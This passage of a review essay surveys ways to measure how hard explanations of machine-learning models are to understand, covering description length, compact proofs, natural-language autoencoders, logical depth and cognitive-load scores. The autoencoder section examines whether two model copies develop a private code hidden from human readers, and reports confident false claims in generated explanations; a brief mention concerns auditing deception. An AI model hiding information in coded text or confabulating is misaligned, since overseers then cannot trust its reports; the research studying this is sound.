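Their diagrams of particular behaviours, such as how the model closes a bracket, are also incomplete. They record how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the output from a diagram without running the original network. If a description must let its reader reproduce the outputs, even a short diagram of this kind does not yet count as one.

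### A cost that depends on the interpreter

None of these bit counts includes the work of connecting a feature or a piece to something that a person already knows. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give this work its own term:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I)

Here M is the network divided into components, and I is the interpretation that assigns human concepts to them. The structural cost, L_rep, is the length of the wiring diagram plus the length of each component's description, and it is the same for every reader. The interpretation cost, L_int, is the length of the account that links the components to human concepts. It is higher when what the components do is further from what the reader already understands. For the clinic's points card, a newcomer and a nurse would have the same structural cost, but the nurse's interpretation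 cost would be lower.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. They also derive a test for whether a new way of dividing up a network is an improvement: it must save at least as many bits of structure as it adds in interpretation. They note that "a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret." Suppose that splitting one component into two saves 500 bits of structure, but the new components need 700 more bits of interpretation. The whole explanation is then 200 bits longer. This could happen when the split replaces components that closely match human concepts with nonlinear ones that do not.

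Most research has concentrated on the structural cost because computers can minimise it automatically. Gauderis and colleagues show that this strategy always works if the code used to measure structure never gives a shorter length to a division that is harder to interpret. They motivate such codes with a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. But their result can't be evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret, because it assumes that they are never harder. They do not measure the interpretation cost for any reader, and they note that standard complexity theory is a poor model of people because it assumes unlimited computing capacity.

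### The length of a proof

Gross and colleagues measure understanding by how much calculation it takes to prove that a network is accurate, without assigning lengths to concepts. Someone who knows nothing about how the network works has to run it on all 16.8 million inputs, but someone who understands it can skip most of them.

The networks find the largest number by giving larger numbers much more attention, which is the share of influence that each input number gets. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. The network then copies the number that received the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, so one of the shorter proofs assumes the worst about order and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. A mathematical property of these networks ensures that if they are right on all the simpler inputs related to a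 given input, they are right on that input too. Even shorter proofs group many inputs together and assume the worst about each group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simpler inputs only | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the simpler inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

Unexplained dimensions are the quantities that someone would still have to look up in the network after accepting a proof's account of how it works. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but they also gave weaker guarantees because the accounts behind them simplify what the network does. Among proofs of the same length, networks that fitted the simplified account more closely got better guarantees. Proof length is therefore more informative than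 a plain bit count, because a short but wrong account of the network produces a poor guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

Noise makes it hard to prove useful guarantees, because a proof must cover the worst case for anything its author does not understand. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices at once, each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation that people could follow for why such errors don't build up in practice.

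The method has only worked on toy networks so far, and even the shortest proofs in the table take a computer about two million operations. A proof's length reflects how much its designers understood, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be for anyone else to reach the same understanding.

### Can a full explanation be much smaller than the network?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how short an explanation of a large network can be. Pessimists think a full explanation has to contain nearly all the information in the weights. Language models store huge numbers of facts, and many of these, like the rows of model B, the patternless lookup table, can't be generated by a rule. If a network's weights fill 10 terabytes, a full explanation might be as long as 10 million novels. Even if human concepts made it a hundred times shorter, it would still be as long as 100,000 novels.

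One reply is that hardly anyone needs a description of the whole network. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users may only have to understand the small part of the network involved in deception. Another reply is that an explanation's length should be compared with that of the full record of what the network does on every input, because the explanation should replace that record, which is vastly longer than the weights.

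The toy networks give some support to both sides. The proof that checks only simpler inputs is about four million times shorter than running every input, so understanding does compress the record. But the proof still takes 33 million operations for a network with only 8,320 weights. The six-word description of the behaviour is far shorter than the weights, but an exact list of its exceptions would be almost as long as the weights. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of the four things the explanation has to describe, and how accurately.

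### Descriptions in ordinary words

Features and pieces of weights are just lists of numbers until someone explains what they mean. There are far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common procedure. A language model reads examples of texts that activate a feature and writes a short label. It then uses the label to predict which of a set of new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so this is a fidelity test with a language model in place of a human reader. The test checks whether the feature is active, but not how strongly.

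A description made of short labels can still be long. At ten words per label, labeling the 65 features active at one layer of GPT-2 for one token takes 650 words, and a glossary of all 25,000 features takes 250,000.

Some more recent tools don't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one token and writes a text about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The two copies correspond to Ayonrinde and colleagues' sender and receiver, but the message between them is in English.

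The fidelity score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A reconstructor that always output the average activations would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate another model's summaries of the input, which typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training, scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. The texts are readable, but each takes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so covering a conversation of 10,000 tokens would take about five million.

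A high score could arise because the two copies have developed a private code, in which the choice of words carries information that no human reader would notice. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. Condensing a text to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. A more readable version can therefore describe the activations less faithfully. The quality of the writing also declined during training, while the fidelity score rose.

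The more serious problem is confabulation, where the verbaliser's texts contain confident but false claims. A text may mention a particular Korean king when the passage concerns only his dynasty. The researchers found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. A wrong detail on the right theme may still help the reconstructor because it points to roughly the right activations. Deleting a single true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim relevant to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to identify the false claims in any particular text.

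A fluent text with a good fidelity score can mislead a reader who takes each sentence literally, because the score measures how well a trained network can recover numbers from the whole text, not whether each sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since those claims are more often correct.

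The texts also describe activations at one point in the network, not the computation between points. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a similar tool that would describe in words the computation between an earlier layer and a later one.

Anyone with the input can check a claim about what it contains. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, and they are usually the ones that matter. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the texts suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers became confident in this explanation only after searching the training data and finding prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

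## Why can a short description be hard to understand?

A short, accurate description in ordinary words can still be hard to understand. The reader may have to carry out many steps or hold many things in mind at once, may not know the concepts, or may be unable to foresee what the description implies.

### Many steps to carry out

Model A repeats one rule: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one. From 9, the sequence runs 28, 14, 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. That is 19 steps, so the answer is no. From 27, the sequence takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A person who keeps count can stop after 100 steps, when the number is 53, because the answer must be yes. With model B, the lookup table, the person finds row 27 and reads the answer.

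At five seconds a step, working through 9 takes about a minute and a half, and working through 27 takes more than eight minutes. The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has an 83% chance of getting 19 steps right in a row, but only a 37% chance of getting 100 right. The description is the same in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference in difficulty.

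In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth that takes this work into account. Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long the shortest program runs. Logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that is about as short as possible. In one common version:

depth(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to print the string x, and s is a small allowance in bits. The allowance matters because a program only a few bits longer may be much faster.

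Model B's 50 answers are shallow because their shortest program contains the whole list and just prints it. A million repetitions of "01" are also shallow, since their very short program does little except write the output. A string is deep when every short program that produces it needs a lot of computation.

A single yes or no is never deep, because a program can print it directly, so to apply the measure to model A, we could use its answers for the first million numbers. That string may still be less deep than it looks, because a slightly longer program can save earlier results and reuse them. People can do the same. The path from 27 passes through 41, 31 and 47, which are the only other numbers up to 50 with the answer yes. Somebody who has worked this out can write "Yes for 27, 31, 41 and 47" on a card. For numbers up to 50, the card is shorter than the rule and takes a second to use.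 For numbers up to a million, a list would still be quick to use but far longer than the rule.

The amount of work also depends on the available tools. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023), a paper on whether formal simplicity makes things easier to learn, gives an example from ancient astronomy. Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre and moved the planets on epicycles, circles whose centres travel around other circles. Astronomers already knew of models with the Sun at the centre, which Endress describes as simpler. But they calculated geometrically, with ruler and compass, and combinations of circles suited those tools very well. They could also make the predictions more precise by adding circles. Endress takes this argument from the historian Lucio Russo and acknowledges that which theory is simpler depends on how simplicity is defined. The example is therefore weak evidence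 about length, but it shows that the best theory for calculation may not be the one with the fewest assumptions.

### Unfamiliar concepts

"Yes for ravens, no for crows" is a six-word description, but it is of little use to someone who cannot tell the two birds apart. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) uses an algorithm that separates these birds as an example of one most people could not predict. An ornithologist could easily predict what it would do.

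Replacing an unfamiliar term with a longer phrase can therefore make a description easier. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build this into a mathematical model of conversation. A listener has asked why something happened and faces a decision that depends on the answer. The speaker prefers the message m with the largest value of

U(m) − Cost(m)

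where U(m) is how well the speaker can expect the listener to do in that decision after hearing m, and Cost(m) is the effort of producing and processing the message.

In one of their examples, "the short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" can refer to the same event. Most listeners will find the first sentence, which is shorter, easier to understand. But the longer sentence is the better explanation for a listener who knows about the event and its fame and has never learned the term "short circuit".

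A longer message can also be worth the extra effort because it is more useful. In another example, Bob wants to confront whoever drank his milk. Both of his roommates, Charlie and Dana, drank some. He scores 1 for confronting both and 0 for confronting only one. If he hears only that Charlie drank some, he doesn't know whether Dana did too. If he started with no suspicion either way, he will confront both half the time, for an average score of ½. Naming both roommates raises the score to 1, so the longer answer is better unless the deduction for its extra effort is more than ½.

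Harding and colleagues conclude that length is "at best an imperfect heuristic" for the simplicity that matters to a listener. Their examples show that a message's length and the effort it requires don't always match, but not how often this happens, because the model's costs are assumed rather than measured. The cost term also combines the speaker's effort with the listener's, so two messages could have the same cost even if one is much harder to understand.

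People find some operations easy without any teaching, even when they are formally more complex. Endress points out that people notice symmetry in a figure more easily than the repetition of a shape, although a program that draws the symmetrical figure has to flip the shape as well as copy and move it. The same rule can be easy with one kind of material and hard with another. Seven-month-old babies who have heard syllable sequences such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" recognise the pattern in "bapopo". Adults failed to learn the equivalent pattern in word classes, such as a noun followed by two verbs, although they could tell nouns from verbs and learn other rules about their order.

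Endress infers that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. The examples don't support a claim that strong, since a list of mismatches doesn't show how often length and difficulty agree. Endress's practical proposal, that a measure of complexity should start from the operations learners actually have, is easier to accept. For example, a programming language with a built-in command for mirror images would make the symmetrical figure short to describe as well as easy to see.

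### Many things to hold in mind

"Give the sum of the nine numbers" and "Give the median of the nine numbers" both have seven words, and most adults know both concepts. The median is the middle number when the numbers are in order. Suppose someone reads the numbers aloud and the listener can't write anything down. The listener can find the sum by remembering only a running total, but to find the median they have to remember all of the first five numbers, because any of those could still be the middle one.

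Models differ in the same way in how much a reader must consider together. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical paper subtitled "Simple isn't easy", asks why statisticians find certain models easy to understand. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

A reader can study a linear model one input at a time, because changing an input by a given amount always has the same effect on the output, whatever the other inputs are. Generalised additive models replace each weight with a curve, but a reader can still plot and inspect each curve separately.

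This advantage disappears when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. In Model C, the clinic's points card, the inputs interact in determining the answer but not the total. Living alone always adds one point, so a nurse can add up the points without thinking about how the statements combine. But that point changes the answer from no to yes only if the other statements add up to exactly 3, which is true of 3 of their 16 combinations. Predicting the total is therefore easier than predicting when living alone will change the answer.

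Decision trees have interactions too, yet people can often understand small trees. Räz argues that they understand a tree differently from a linear model, whose behavior in one place shows how it behaves everywhere. The reader of a tree starts with all possible inputs, follows how the questions divide them into groups, and looks up the answer for each group separately, since the answer in one branch reveals nothing about the others.

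Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to interpret: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complex interactions. There is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. MARS, a method that combines features of linear models and trees, adds a penalty for extra variables to a penalty for extra splits, and no theory determines how to weight the two. Description length does provide a common scale, since it converts everything into bits, but a bit used to describe an extra input may not take the reader as much effort as a bit used to describe an interaction. Räz argues from the mathematical properties of textbook models, so researchers would have to test people to find out how much each property matters.

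### Consequences that nobody can foresee

A procedure with many steps can still be easy to predict. "Add 2 a hundred times" takes a hundred steps, but the result is obviously 200 more than the starting number. No one knows of such a shortcut for Model A. The sequence takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27, and 18 from 28. *Selection Rules and Channel Structure in a Base Octave Model* (2026) notes that whether the number is odd or even at one step does not determine the path after that.

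Model A's rule comes from the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, which holds that the sequence reaches 1 from every starting number. Evans (2026), in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős as saying that "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." The conjecture is still open, although ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists a partial result from September 2026. Lech Mazur proved that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. The proof does not identify those numbers, but 27 is not among them because it takes more than the 34 steps this limit would allow.

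Using model A doesn't require the Collatz conjecture to be true, because 100 steps always settle the answer. But readers have no known way to see the answer without taking the steps. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) suggests that predicting a path may require essentially simulating it. Mathematicians have failed to find a shortcut, but they have not proved that none exists.

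Some of model A's behaviour is easy to predict. A power of two is halved at every step, so 1,024 takes ten steps and gives a no. Doubling a starting number adds exactly one step, so 54 takes 112 and gives a yes. Every number above 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, must give a yes, because 100 halvings could not bring it down to 1. Knowing these rules doesn't tell a reader the answer for 27.

### Is it enough to grasp the assumptions?

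Whether model A counts as easy to understand depends on what a person has to grasp. Scorzato equates interpretability with the brevity of a model's assumptions, and for him it is enough to grasp those assumptions. He starts from Miller's definition, which concerns understanding the cause of a decision, and argues that the causes of a model's outputs are exactly the assumptions needed to derive them, so the steps in between don't matter. Physicists, for example, often need computers to carry out millions of operations to get a prediction from a theory. No expert could reproduce those operations by hand, but a few equations determine them all, and physicists understand the equations.

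Kim, Khanna and Koyejo define a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Scorzato objects that this doesn't specify which tools the user may have. A user with unlimited tools could run a copy of any neural network, which would make every network perfectly interpretable, while allowing no tools would make most of modern science uninterpretable. He accepts the definition for image recognition, where human vision is the obvious tool, but not as a general definition.

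Räz describes a criterion between the two, proposed by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In their view, a representation is intelligible to a person to the extent that the person can anticipate its qualitative consequences without exact calculation. For example, an engineer might see that a bridge will sag more under a heavier load without working out by how much. Scorzato considers his view consistent with theirs, because they also reject the idea that understanding means tracing every step of a mechanism. But he adds that experts learn to anticipate consequences by extrapolating from results they already know, and that even experts need a computer to predict most outcomes of most modern scientific models.

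These three standards rank the small models differently.

| What a person must be able to do | Model A (halve or triple) | Model B (lookup table) | Model C (points card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the assumptions | Easy: one short rule | Hard: 50 separate rows | Easy: five scores and a threshold |
| Predict efficiently by hand | Hard: up to 100 steps | Easy: one look-up | Easy: a short sum |
| Anticipate consequences without calculating | Possible only in special cases | Impossible: the answers have no pattern | Easy: a recent fall nearly always means yes |

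Scorzato's position makes sense for his purpose, judging how reliable a model is. Someone reviewing model A for mistakes needs to see its whole rule but does not have to run it from 27 in their head. But a person affected by the model's next answer needs to know what that answer will be, or at least what would change it. Scorzato concedes in a footnote that knowing the assumptions is necessary but not sufficient for working out how an output would change.

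Räz gives a reason to require more than the assumptions. To understand a model, people must know to some extent what it does, and they must know this before they can understand why it does it. Linear models and small trees meet this requirement because a reader can see the shape of the whole function. Model A is a short rule that produces a function with no visible shape, so neither of the routes Räz describes leads to understanding it.

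A test can meet the objection about tools by stating which ones are allowed, such as pen and paper, with one minute per case. Under those conditions, most adults could probably use models B and C, but would fail on model A when the starting number is 27. The result would depend on the people tested. Scorzato wants to avoid this, so he defines interpretability as a property of the assumptions, which means differences in skill no longer count. But the same short equation still takes a beginner more effort than an expert.

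### Discovering a rule from its behaviour

People can sometimes predict a model's outputs without a description of it, by watching what it does. Popowski and colleagues studied when this works for the ranking algorithms that order posts on social media. According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the concept behind it readily comes to mind. It is compact if people can treat its behaviour as a single concept, as they do when they think of likes, replies and views together as "engagement". It is aligned if it applies the concept in the same way as the person does.

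The theory does not include the number of calculations inside the algorithm. A large language model that ranks posts by writing quality has billions of parameters, but people already have a concept of good writing, and their judgments may largely match its rankings. Conversely, a simple count can be unpredictable if nobody thinks to count that thing.

The researchers tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 algorithms with about 50 participants each. The algorithms covered every combination of the three conditions.

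| Ranking rule | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best writing, as rated by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest share of commas among the punctuation marks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant saw a feed of political posts that one algorithm had ranked, with the high-ranked posts at the top. They practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each attempt whether they were right. Then they made more predictions without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

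Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest. Their accuracy was 79.6% on the least predictable algorithm that met all the conditions and 61.6% on the most predictable of the others. Only the three-way interaction was statistically significant. Its odds ratio was 6.2, meaning that having all three conditions together multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 6.2, on top of any effects of the conditions singly or in pairs. When all the estimated effects are combined, the odds were about nine times as high with all three conditions as with none.

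This is strong evidence that a computationally complex algorithm can be easy to predict, but weaker evidence for the theory's claim that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient. The researchers themselves decided which conditions each algorithm met, only five algorithms met all three, and every post was about politics. Random noise also limits how well even someone who knows the rule can predict a ranking, so part of the drop for the noisy algorithms was unavoidable.

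The experiment is also weak evidence of how hard a description is to understand, because participants never received one and had to infer the rule from examples. "Highest share of commas among the punctuation marks" is a short phrase that any literate adult can understand and apply by counting. Participants did poorly with that algorithm because few of them thought of commas, so their results show how hard the rule was to discover rather than how hard it was to follow.

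Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm was using. Those whose description matched the real rule completely predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, and those with a close match predicted 90%. Of the roughly 250 people who saw an algorithm that met all three conditions, 125 gave a close or complete match, compared with 8 of the roughly 1,000 who saw the other algorithms. (The paper gives the first share as 61%, which doesn't fit its own counts.) Finding the rule was evidently the main obstacle, since people who found it could apply it easily. But nearly all of them had simple rules such as "most likes", so the 97.5% doesn't show how well people would apply a complicated formula if someone explained it to them.

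Some participants predicted well with the wrong rule. One put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, scored almost perfectly by ranking posts of a certain age lower. In the posts they saw, the features these participants used happened to correlate with the ones the algorithms used.

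## Can cognitive effort be calculated from a model without testing people?

A calculation from a model can at best estimate cognitive load, the demand on working memory, and not how hard a particular reader will try. Several research groups have proposed scores for cognitive load. A score would be much cheaper than an experiment, and a designer could compute it for thousands of candidate models. But someone first has to decide what counts as one unit of load and how the units add up.

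Many developers use a model's length as the measure. In symbolic regression, where a program searches for an equation that fits the data, *GENSR* (2026) scores an equation's interpretability by its number of tokens, and *GESR* (2026) counts the nodes in its expression tree. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) warns that even fairly small equations of this kind can be hard to understand for domain experts without a strong mathematical background.

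### Elements that interact

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed to improve teaching, distinguishes three sources of load. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as a diagram printed on a different page from its key. Germane load is the necessary work of learning. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and depends on what the learner already knows. A score calculated from a model estimates intrinsic load, because the model doesn't determine how someone will present it.

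Intrinsic load increases with element interactivity, the number of elements that a learner has to consider at the same time. A student can learn a list of twenty foreign words one word at a time, but has to think about all the words in a word-order rule together. The rule may therefore place a greater load on working memory, even if it involves only four words.

Schemas reduce the number of elements a person has to handle. Someone who knows the dot product (multiply two lists item by item, then add up the results) can treat it as one element, while anyone else has to deal with the multiplication and the addition separately.

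### From a program to a score

*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) uses this theory to calculate a score for any algorithm and any group of users. Its introductory example is a program that works out total revenue from a list of prices and quantities sold.

The first step is to draw the algorithm as a control flow graph, a diagram of the order in which a program's operations run. A theorem from 1966 shows that any algorithm can be built from three structures: one operation after another, a choice that depends on a condition, and a loop. The revenue program starts with a total of zero and loops through the list, multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the result to the total.

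Next, they list the schemas that the users have. Here a novice knows addition and multiplication, and an expert also knows the dot product.

They then turn the control flow graph into an operation context graph by replacing each part with the highest-level schema the user has for it. The novice's graph has two operations, multiplication and addition, while the expert's has only the dot product. The loop disappears because people think of adding up all the items, not of looping through them. A condition, such as counting only items that cost more than $10, becomes a context attached to the operations it affects.

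Finally, they count the interacting elements for each operation. These are the operation itself, its parents (the operations whose results it uses directly) and its contexts. They raise e, which is about 2.718, to the power of this count and add up the results for all operations:

score = Σ e^(contexts + parent operations + 1)

For the revenue of all items, the novice's multiplication has one element. The addition has two, because it uses the result of the multiplication. Each further condition adds one element to every operation.

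| Task | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of all items | e + e² = 10.1 | e = 2.7 |
| Only items over $10 | e² + e³ = 27.5 | e² = 7.4 |
| Only items over $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ = 74.7 | e³ = 20.1 |

"Add up price times quantity for all items" has eight words, and "Add up price times quantity for items over $10" has nine. The extra condition adds one word but multiplies the score by 2.7.

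Descriptions of very different lengths can also get nearly the same score. Twenty isolated operations, with no parents or contexts, score 20 × e = 54.4. One operation with four interacting elements, which the reader must think about at the same time, scores e⁴ = 54.6.

### What Lalor and Guo assume

Lalor and Guo test no people, so their numbers depend on assumptions, including that load grows exponentially with the number of interacting elements. They argue that load rises faster than the number of elements, but acknowledge that other nonlinear functions could replace the exponential. The choice of function can reverse a ranking. With powers of 2 instead of e, the twenty isolated operations score 40 and the single operation scores 16, but with powers of 3 they score 60 and 81. We would need data from people to know which is harder.

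The list of schemas is another assumption. In a second example, Lalor and Guo compare two recommender algorithms, which predict how a user will rate an item. They base two levels of expertise on the syllabuses of a US high-school equivalency test, which doesn't include vector and matrix multiplication, and a mathematics test for graduate admissions, which does. An algorithm that combines average ratings scores 172 at both levels. One that looks for users with similar tastes scores 360 at the lower level and 259 at the higher. They conclude that this confirms the common belief that the averaging algorithm is more interpretable. But agreement with a common belief is weak evidence, and a syllabus shows what people may have studied, not what they can do in one step.

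Lalor and Guo also offer a proof that knowing more schemas never raises a user's score. They assume that fewer operations mean a lower score, which is not always true. Suppose a user has to add three earlier results. Adding two of them and then the third takes two operations with two parents each, which score 2 × e³ = 40.2 in total. A more skilled user who can add all three in one step uses one operation with three parents and gets a higher score, e⁴ = 54.6. Letting users choose the easiest method they know would fix this, but Lalor and Guo assume that people always use their highest-level schemas.

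The score also doesn't depend on how many times a step is repeated; Lalor and Guo point out that a thousand more iterations wouldn't change it. That makes sense for measuring how hard a rule is to understand, but not how hard it is for a person to carry out. On a plausible reading of their method, model C, the clinic's points card, scores 14.8: 7.4 for adding the points of the true statements and 7.4 for comparing the total with 4. A card with fifty statements would score the same. Model A, the halve-or-triple rule, has the same score for 6 as for 27, though 27 takes far more steps.

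### Counting the steps for one case

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) counts the operations a computer performs to get from a particular input to the output. In a decision tree, each question on the path takes three operations: reading a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. In the paper's example tree, one input takes five questions and 17 operations, while another takes ten questions and 32 operations, even though the tree's description length is the same for both.

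They tested this count of operations on 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Participants then said what each output would be after a small change to the input. They took longer on tasks with more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a neural network.

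The evidence that the operation count predicts mistakes is weaker. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose only for decision trees. The neural networks all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from that of the model type. For both the neural networks and the logistic regressions, participants also worked on a form with a box for each intermediate result, so they had little to remember. This may be why the count predicted time better than accuracy.

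An operation count also misses shortcuts, such as adding 200 instead of adding 2 a hundred times. In the experiment, people spent much less time on the changed input than on the original, so they probably didn't repeat the whole calculation.

### Counting what a person has to keep in mind

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score for logic programs, which are lists of rules that a computer can run. The score, called cognitive cost, is the total length of all the statements the program evaluates while answering a question, so it depends on both length and running time.

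A statement's name and an unknown each count as 1, and a constant counts as 1 for each character. A board in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) therefore counts as 10: 1 for the name "board" and 9 for the squares. Finding a legal move takes three entries. The first is the question, which contains the name "move", the current board and an unknown new board, so it counts as 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. The second is the answer, which contains the name and both boards, so it counts as 1 + 10 + 10 = 21. The third is "true", which counts as 1, so the total is 34.

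The researchers call this a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, but unlike the original, it rises with the number of steps, so it would differ between 6 and 27 in model A. It still depends heavily on notation. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same cost to a program that merges sorted lists. To merge the single numbers 1 and 0, a person only has to see that 0 is smaller than 1. The calculated cost is 60, almost twice that of the move, mainly because the notation repeats the computer's bookkeeping in every statement.

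This research aims to meet a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie set in 1988, that a machine should be able to teach people what it has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that the way to test whether a hypothesis is comprehensible is to find out whether people can use it correctly. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues try to predict when people can, and propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. An explanation won't help if following it takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules. It will do harm if its program is so large that learners would have to search through too many possible programs to find it.

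The number of possible programs is mⁿ × p^((1+j)n), where n is the number of rules in the program, m the number of templates for a rule, p the number of basic concepts and j the maximum number of conditions per rule. With four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions per rule, there are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and 34 billion with seven.

To test the window, they disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. They compared 29 online participants who practised with explanations to 29 who practised without them. In positions that a player could win in one move, the explanations made no significant difference, as expected, because applying the rule took no less effort than looking for the winning move. The explanations helped in positions that took two moves, where the rule told players to count pairs (two marks in a line with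 the third square empty), so they didn't have to search ahead. In positions that took three moves, people did worse after seeing the explanations, which came from a program with seven rules.

These results fit the window, but the researchers set the size limit only after testing, based on how much of the strategy the same participants could describe. The limit was two rules for the online participants and four for a group of students. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and the analysis of the students' scores covered only nine people. The effort of following a rule can be calculated without testing people, but researchers still have to test them to find the size limit.

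The 2022 study somewhat supports treating a familiar operation as one unit, as Lalor and Guo do. A sorting program takes five rules from scratch but only three if merging is already available, and novices understood sorting better if they learned merging first.

### Taking the weights from people

Researchers can also test one group of people, fit a formula to the results, and then use it to score new models. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* did this with the answers of 334 people to questions about equations. Its measure of interpretability is the share of correct answers multiplied by how confident people were in them. The fitted formula, in percentage points, is:

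79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. A nesting applies one such operation directly to the result of another. Adding "+ y" to an equation adds two symbols and one operation, which lowers the prediction by 0.9 points. Changing sin(x) to cos(sin(x)) adds only one symbol but lowers the prediction by 8.6 points, as much as adding nine or ten terms like "+ y".

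The formula accounts for only about half of the variation in the survey. It is based on just 73 data points, because the researchers pooled all the answers about equations with the same four counts. They also pooled answers from people with different levels of expertise, so the formula gives the same prediction for a mathematician as for someone who remembers little mathematics.

The researchers then used the formula to guide a symbolic regression program on 13 datasets and compared the results with those from minimising length alone. Equations found with the formula were often slightly longer but had fewer nested functions, and they usually fitted the data better. The researchers thought these equations were arguably easier to interpret but did not check this with a new group of people.

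In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) developed a similar score for charts. They worked with generalised additive models, which show the effect of each input as a curve. Their unit is the visual chunk, a stretch of the curve between two turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks. Straight-line graphs and bars have their own weights.

To estimate the weights, they timed 305 people studying charts about house prices, after warning them that the charts would disappear. A straight-line graph had the same weight as 1.83 chunks of a curve. The paper gives the weight of a bar as 0.686, but this seems to be relative to a straight-line graph. The paper's equation implies that a bar's weight is about 1.2 relative to a chunk of a curve. The fitted equation, which also included age and how well people remembered the charts, explained about a third of the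 variation in the logarithm of reading time.

The data give little support for counting turning points. For a fixed number of curves, more chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The researchers then merged curves and chunks into one term, because nearly all their curves had about the same number of chunks. The study is therefore better evidence for counting curves than for counting chunks.

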